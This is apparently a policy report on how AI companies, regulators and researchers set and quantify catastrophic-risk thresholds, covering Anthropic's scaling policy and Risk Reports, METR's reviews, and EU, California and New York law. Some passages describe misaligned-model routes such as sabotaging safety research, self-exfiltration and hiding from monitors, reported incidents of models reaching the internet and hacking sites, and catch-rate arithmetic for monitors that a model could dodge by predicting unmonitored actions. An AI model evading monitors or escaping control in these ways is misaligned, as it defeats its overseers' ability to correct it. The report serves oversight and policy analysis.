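The table gives one typical threshold from each company. Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The others come from 2025 editions: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August).

| Company | Threshold | What it concerns | Severity | Probability of harm |
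|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Capability | In words: "catastrophic damages" | None |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats | Capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
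| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Capability, defined by its effect on risk | In words | None |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Capability, defined by its outcome | In words | None |
| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Performance of a safeguard | More than 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars | None |

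Google DeepMind comes close to setting a risk threshold, because it uses the term "expected harm", which is a probability multiplied by a severity. But it gives no figure for either, so an outsider can't tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

xAI does give a figure, but it is a test result. Suppose a model answers 1 in 20 restricted requests, and someone words the same request in 50 different ways. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Whether anybody is then harmed depends on who is asking and what else they need.

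Anthropic pairs its capability threshold with a risk standard. Once a model crosses the threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic uses the word "significantly" where Koessler and colleagues' version of such a limit had a space for the number of percentage points.

Limits stated in words can still change what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

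### A scoring of 12 frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI completed in December 2025. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the overall score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

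| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Risk tolerances are in the bottom row, where even the imaginary company scores poorly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from other industries, but that analyzing AI risk may need methods that are still being developed. This supports the view that poor estimates are the obstacle to numerical limits. But missing methods can't explain the low scores in the top row, because companies already know how to involve internal auditors and appoint a dedicated executive risk officer. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a risk officer was also zero.

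Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and none stated it as a severity multiplied by a probability. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could check. None scored above 10 per cent on measurable thresholds for the safeguards on a released model. xAI's 1-in-20 rule is measurable, but under the benchmark a company should also match each safeguard threshold to a level of danger and show by risk modelling that meeting the threshold keeps the risk within its tolerance.

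This benchmark comes from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Campos also worked on the scoring. A company that thinks probabilities are premature for AI will score badly on the benchmark, however carefully it has considered the question. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that the scoring involved judgement. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, which they acknowledge as well.

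The scores are also ageing. Anthropic's 34 per cent belongs to a policy that it rewrote two months after the study.

### From safety levels to "strong arguments"

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each listing the protections needed for models of a certain capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

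Anthropic's early policy contained some fixed numbers, though not probabilities of harm. It required Anthropic to test its models every three months and to leave a sixfold margin of further scaling between the tests and the next danger level. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one field it had not designed tests that could establish the margin. It lengthened the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold requirement. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the three-day delay allowed better tests, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the margin.

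These two cases fit the two explanations for missing numbers. Anthropic dropped the margin because nobody could estimate it reliably. The deadline was easy to measure, but it exposed a breach that a promise to test "regularly" would have hidden. Anthropic had a sensible reason for changing the deadline, as it found that a three-month cycle led teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. Anthropic itself also disclosed the breach.

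Anthropic made the larger change on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Under the previous policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

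Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match their protections. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

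Anthropic also stopped specifying lists of controls for future models, having found them "overly rigid". It instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument may be that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would stop it from doing harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases in September 2026. A safety case can include probabilities but doesn't have to, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

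Anthropic sets out its arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

### One threshold, reworded four times

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It contains one threshold with a number, for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic added this threshold in 2024 and has reworded it four times.

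| Date | The AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified: this means the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers |
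| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI, and looks likely to accelerate further |

Doubling the rate of progress requires far more than doubling a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At twice that rate, two years of progress would fit into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

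Anthropic's numerical threshold did not end the arguments about what should count as crossing it. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools doubled it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided in July that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it says has been hard to define.

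So even a numerical capability threshold requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Ordinary capability tests are also becoming less useful. Axios reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models. Koessler and colleagues had recommended relying on capability thresholds partly because testers can measure capabilities better than risks. That advantage shrinks when models score near the maximum on every test.

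### How Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment

When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. It covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment comes closest to calculating the risk.

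Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a well-informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model. The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from such computations after safeguards are applied. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, or copying itself to outside computers.

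It then divides misalignment into kinds. Known misalignment is the sort that staff have reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, showing up across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in narrow conditions that tests might miss. For each kind:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* goes through the terms and the rating that Anthropic gives each one:

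| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very low | not rated | somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | low, for chance and harm together | – | low |

Anthropic also rates as low the risk from routes outside its list of eight and from misalignment that someone creates deliberately.

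The structure matches an expected loss calculation, as in a FAIR analysis. But nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low", so readers have to supply their own numbers. For the middle row, one reader might assume a 0.1 per cent chance of pervasive misalignment, a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 20 per cent chance that the safeguards fail. Another might assume 2, 50 and 40 per cent.

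0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004, or one in 250

Both readers could accept every word in the row, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

A further weakness in Anthropic's claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely is that the four weaker claims supporting it could fail together. These concern its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, its training methods and its alignment tests. Anthropic calls the problem "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. If each line of evidence would miss the problem one time in five, and the four were independent, all four would miss it one time in 625. But all of them become much weaker if models can hide what they are doing. This would be a common-cause failure, which nuclear engineers had to learn to include in their risk estimates.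 If there is a one-in-20 chance that models can hide what they are doing, and hiding defeats all four lines of evidence, the chance of missing the problem rises to about one in 19.

Anthropic's first claim is that models probably lack strong covert abilities. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail without this one. Putting numbers on the argument would show how much of the total risk comes from this assumption, and therefore how valuable a better test for covert abilities would be.

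### What "very low" and "low" mean

In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The passages that reviewers quote do not tie the change to a probability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's 186-page report, Mowshowitz does not think "very low", "low" or "medium" has a strict definition. Anthropic wrote of automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

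Anthropic chose the higher rating because of a series of cybersecurity incidents. In one evaluation, according to Mowshowitz, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Staff noticed only when they reviewed old records after a separate incident at OpenAI. Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

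A one-word rating such as "low" can't show whether Anthropic raised its best guess of the risk or only became less sure of it. If Anthropic had given a range, it could have kept the lower end where it was and moved the upper end from, say, one in 1,000 to one in 100. Readers would then know that its best guess had hardly changed but that it trusted the guess less. After reading the same arguments, Mowshowitz was inclined to say "medium", and no future event is likely to show which rating was right.

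Anthropic does have numbers for parts of the problem. It argues that safeguards would prevent most harm because a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, monitors would cover some of them and catch at least one, and staff would then step in. One monitor checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions taken by the company's most common coding agents. If it flags half of the bad actions it checks, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of catching a single attempt and a 74 per cent chance (1 − 0.875^10) of catching at least one of ten attempts.

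The 50 per cent figure is invented, but Anthropic could measure the real one by planting bad actions, and it already runs tests of this kind. The calculation also assumes that a model makes its attempts at random. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of what Anthropic doesn't monitor, and the chance of catching a model that did so would be lower.

Like nuclear analysts, labs can therefore check parts of the estimate but not the total. They can count small failures, such as escapes from a test environment or harmful actions that a monitor missed. But these counts may be a poor guide to how often a new model will fail, because it may behave quite differently from the last one.

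### METR's reviews

Anthropic lets outsiders criticise its Risk Reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

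METR mainly criticized a survey of staff about how they used the model. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of "very low" risk on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field.

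METR thus found the rating acceptable but not the argument for it. A reader who judged the report only by its conclusion would not have learned how sound the reasoning was, and the reasoning matters more than the conclusion for the next model.

METR reviewed the August report in more depth, because Anthropic gave it a private version and a large amount of unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold, the doubling of progress described above. Anthropic believed that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Its best model scored 62.8 per cent on an internal test of how well models diagnose past research problems, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its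 researchers would score about 85 per cent.

Anthropic and METR disagree about whether a particular quantity has doubled, which more data could settle. That disagreement is more useful than their agreement that the risk is "low", because they may mean different things by that word. Two weeks after METR's review, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

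Reviewers still work on terms the company sets. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

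### The case for flexibility and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument against fixed limits is that the science isn't ready. It says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. This is a reasonable objection to setting a precise limit but a weaker one to publishing estimates, because experts who disagree can publish the range of their answers. If Anthropic's staff put the chance of some disaster at anything from one in 10,000 to one in 20, outsiders would learn more from that range than from the word "low".

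The collective action argument explains why a company might refuse to promise that it will stop at a certain level of risk while its rivals continue, but it also fails to explain why the company can't say how high it thinks the risk is. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if other companies' models would pose much the same danger. Stating a probability would be a natural way to keep that promise.

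In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), raises a different objection to thinking in probabilities. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. He is discussing whether to build AI at all, not how to write a safety framework. His objection doesn't apply to estimates that change with people's decisions, as a reactor's estimated risk does when the plant changes its maintenance crews.

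Critics worry more that flexible rules let companies become less careful. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. A stated tolerance would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards. They add that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could all become less careful together.

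Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, counted version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings because it dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility, and that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety elsewhere, such as delaying a model and blocking many biology requests. The post *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal view from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and argues that people had mistaken it for something more binding.

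Mowshowitz now expects that if any leading lab's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but wants them to require much stronger reasons for doing so when a model is about to break it.

Anthropic's record gives this worry some support. On 10 February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. It narrowed the threshold again a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. However, Anthropic explained each change in public, and the same sequence would occur if it were honestly trying to fix a badly worded rule. An outsider can't tell from the documents which explanation is right.

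Publishing a numerical limit also exposes a company to legal risk, because California can fine large developers that violate their own frameworks, and a numerical limit is easier to enforce than a qualitative one. Anthropic handles such legal requirements in a separate compliance document. Even with numerical limits, a lab, like a bank, would have a reason to bend the rules by producing low risk estimates.

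### A limit on capability measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a different kind of number, limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word that actually comes next, and:

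perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is that probability. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Any lab can calculate this in the same way on the same text, which makes it much easier to compare than "meaningful assistance".

A perplexity threshold is a very general capability threshold. Two models with equal perplexity could carry quite different risks if only one refuses to help with weapons, or if only one has its weights published.

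Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

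Anthropic could publish its perplexity figures within four days because they are routine to calculate, but there is no such routine way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

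## What laws and codes ask of AI risk thresholds

The main rules for frontier AI, in the European Union, California and New York, require companies to manage catastrophic risks and publish how they do so, but none requires a numerical estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The EU comes closest, because companies that sign its code of practice promise to estimate probability, though they may do so in words rather than numbers.

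### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (DigiCon, *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft*). The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the most advanced models carry extra ones. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default way for companies to show compliance.

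The chapter on safety and security, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It then accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative estimates, and gives three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
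- a risk matrix in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact
- a risk matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

So a risk matrix is enough, and so is a single word.

The Code also requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimation. If several labs started publishing usable probabilities, the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the Commission, could argue that a one-word score no longer met this standard. A company could reply that the Code explicitly allows such scores. The experts who led the drafting recommended revising the Code regularly, for example every two years. A revision would settle whether one-word scores are enough more reliably than an argument about what "state-of-the-art" means.

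### What makes a risk acceptable under the Code

The Code requires signatories to explain in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They may add risk estimates to these definitions. The Code therefore requires capability thresholds but leaves risk thresholds optional, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended.

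CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk, but they fix it in advance and so can't adjust it just before releasing a model. This protection is limited because a company can update its framework as long as it records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

A tier's definition can also have almost no content. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document, defines an unacceptable tier as "a level of risk at which the risk would be unacceptable" without adequate protections. That definition alone doesn't rule out any level of risk, though METR also lists factors a company should consider, including the scale and probability of harm.

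Two of the Code's less prominent provisions do favour numbers. One requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment and mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as a factor. A company can only know how accurate its past assessments were if it stated them in a form that could be checked against what happened. The other requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The Code is therefore stricter about forecasts of capability than about forecasts of harm. If a company predicts that it will reach the next tier between March and September, the AI Office will know by October whether the prediction was right.

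A signatory must give the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model. The report contains the risk estimates, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and the conditions under which the signatory's case for going ahead would fail. The public may see only a summary.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can therefore penalise a company for failing to assess its risks, but would struggle to do so if the company had assessed them in words rather than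 numbers.

### California's 50 casualties and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for severity. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a specified kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material".

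The three hypothetical models below illustrate this effect. Each could cause one kind of incident that the law covers, with little property damage.

| Model | People killed or seriously injured | Yearly chance | Average casualties per year | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 in 10 | 6 | Almost certainly |
| B | 60 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0006 | Depends on "foreseeable and material" |
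| C | 40 | 1 in 2 | 20 | No |

Model C causes the most harm on average but falls outside the definition because its incidents are too small. This may be deliberate, since other laws deal with smaller accidents. Models A and B differ in likelihood by a factor of 10,000, but a company's lawyers would have to distinguish them using only the definition's two adjectives for likelihood. An earlier draft set the severity limit at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators later halved that number but did not change the wording on likelihood.

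The law applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts their number at about five to eight. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These are again capability thresholds, and the company chooses them. It can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

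California's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of 10 billion dollars, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 300 million dollars. The California law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

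That exception applies differently to estimates and limits. If a company publishes an honest estimate that one of its models has a one-in-5,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and later evidence suggests one in 500, the exception probably protects it. But if the company had promised not to release any model with an estimated chance above one in 1,000, and then released one that it put at one in 500, it would have broken its own framework, which the exception does not cover. Companies are therefore fairly free under the law to publish estimates, but they have a reason to avoid numerical limits.

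New York's RAISE Act initially described likelihood differently from California's law. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least 1 billion dollars of damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which made the standard narrower than California's. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, a 10 per cent chance of such harm would not have met the standard.

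Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. The agreed penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but not to state a probability.

### California's first year

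*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most thorough study of how California is carrying out its law, SB 53. It explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and relies on government to verify what they report. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policies. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait.

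The study finds that California still has to strengthen the "verify" half by building up the organisations that evaluate models and ensuring that companies report enough about serious incidents. It leaves open how detailed companies' frameworks should be, and predicts that the choices California makes now will shape its approach for years. Some of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in these issues. One member of the writing group now works at the state office that receives the companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

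SB 53 does not let that office dictate what a threshold looks like, so California would probably need a new law to require probabilities. A standard that called for numerical estimates would put some indirect pressure on companies, because they must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. In computer security, however, standards mostly helped keep the risk matrix in use.

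### A federal hazard scale

The US Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require an annual independent audit and published frameworks that cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it by September. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether it contained numerical limits.

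*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would take the choice of thresholds away from companies. It calls for NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies to agree within six months on a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check that the safeguards matched the level.

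The proposed scale is ordinal, and the proposal contains no probabilities. This is less of a problem than in a risk matrix, because nobody would need to multiply the levels. Laboratory biosafety levels, one of the proposal's two models, work the same way. A laboratory that handles a level 3 germ follows the rules for level 3 without needing to know how much more dangerous the germ is than a level 2 germ.

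The other model, the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, is a weaker comparison. Officials assign those categories largely by the amount of radioactive material on the site, which staff can measure. AI has no comparable physical quantity, so the agencies would have to rely on capability tests, which are becoming less useful. An ordinal scale also can't show whether a level 3 cyber hazard deserves as much money and attention as a level 3 biological one.

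The federal scale resembles Anthropic's original safety levels in design. Federal agencies might find fixed lists of protections too rigid, as Anthropic did, but a company under the federal scale could not rewrite the levels when its model was about to reach one. The agencies would also test the scale against real incidents, which could show whether the models that caused them would have received a high rating.

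### Whether to require a number

Requiring companies to state a probability would let regulators compare companies that now describe their risks in the same words. Regulators could also add up risks across companies, which they can't do with ratings. Suppose each of eight companies puts the yearly chance of its models causing a catastrophe at one in 1,000, which it might reasonably call "low". If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company's models cause a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.999^8, or about one in 125. A government might find that unacceptable.

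The other attraction of numerical limits is enforcement. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, and argued that the labs could not be trusted to write the rules. The groups didn't ask for probabilities, but a numerical limit would serve their purpose better than a word that each company interprets for itself.

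A regulator could easily check whether a company's estimate was below the limit, but not whether the estimate was right. Suppose the true risk at each of the eight companies is one in 100 a year, ten times what they report. There is still a 67 per cent chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe (0.99^40), and the low estimates will then appear justified. Companies would know this, and that a higher figure could delay a product, so they would have the same incentive as the banks to keep their estimates low.

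Regulators could have experts examine the method behind an estimate instead of waiting for a disaster, as the NRC does with nuclear plants. Few people can do this for AI yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that proposed federal requirements rely on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to develop. The experts who led drafting of the EU's chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The objection also applies to requirements stated in words, since an assessor without good tests can't confirm that a risk is "low" any better than that it is one in 1,000. But a false number may do more damage, because people are more likely to rely on it.

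A law could require companies to publish a risk estimate without setting a limit on it. Each company would give a range, its assumptions and its method, while capability thresholds would still determine which safeguards it needed. Companies would gain less from a low figure, since it would not by itself permit a release, though they would still want to reassure customers and investors. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply to such estimates with little change, but it has an exception for reasonable statements. When informed people can differ by a factor of 100 or more, a court would find it hard to call even a very optimistic figure unreasonable.

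Companies could also forecast events that happen more often than catastrophes. SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents, which include some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If each company also had to predict how many incidents it would report over the next 12 months, officials could then check the forecasts. They would learn which companies understood their own models well enough to predict such failures, unless companies underreported incidents to improve their scores.

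## Attempts to estimate and insure AI risk in numbers

The law lets AI companies describe their risks in words, but several research groups have tried to estimate them in numbers. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues explained how a company could use such estimates before they were reliable enough to base decisions on directly. The company would set a risk threshold, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level would become its capability threshold, which staff could check with tests. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to decide which safeguards all plants need.

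Companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause a disaster, not how likely it is to, which is one reason for working in this order. This can make a capability threshold too strict, for example if the people who want to misuse the ability can't get access to the model. A limit on harm also lets a company find better or cheaper safeguards, whereas a rule that names particular safeguards may soon become outdated.

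Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to "inform" decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that an estimate suggested was too loose, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This approach is sensible while estimates are poor, but it gives companies an easy excuse to keep a loose threshold, because there is nearly always good reason to distrust a rough estimate.

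Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor evaluate each stage of a biological attack, so that nobody estimates the total and companies find it harder to produce low figures on purpose. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit on acceptable risk. Existing limits offer little guidance, since the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

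### A cyberattack as a chain of estimates

SaferAI, the group that scored the companies' frameworks, has built models of the kind this plan needs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four factors, in a breakdown similar to FAIR's:

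yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers split an attack's chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies together each step's chance of success, given that the previous step worked.

They then estimated each factor twice. The first estimate, the baseline, is for a world where AI gives attackers no significant help. It is based on police and industry statistics, past cases and expert review. The second is for attackers with unrestricted access to an AI model of a given ability. The difference between the two is called uplift.

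The invented figures below are for criminals who lock small companies' files and demand a ransom.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of breaking in | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then taking over the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 80% | 80% |
| Harm per success | 250,000 dollars | 250,000 dollars |
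| Yearly harm | 20 million dollars | 54 million dollars |

AI adds 34 million dollars of harm a year. If the chance of breaking in with AI is really 30 per cent, double the estimate for that one step, the total harm doubles to 108 million dollars, but the harm added by AI (the uplift) grows by a factor of 2.6, to 88 million. If the chance is half the estimate, the uplift is only 7 million. Uplift is more sensitive to such errors than the total because it is the total minus a fixed baseline of 20 million dollars.

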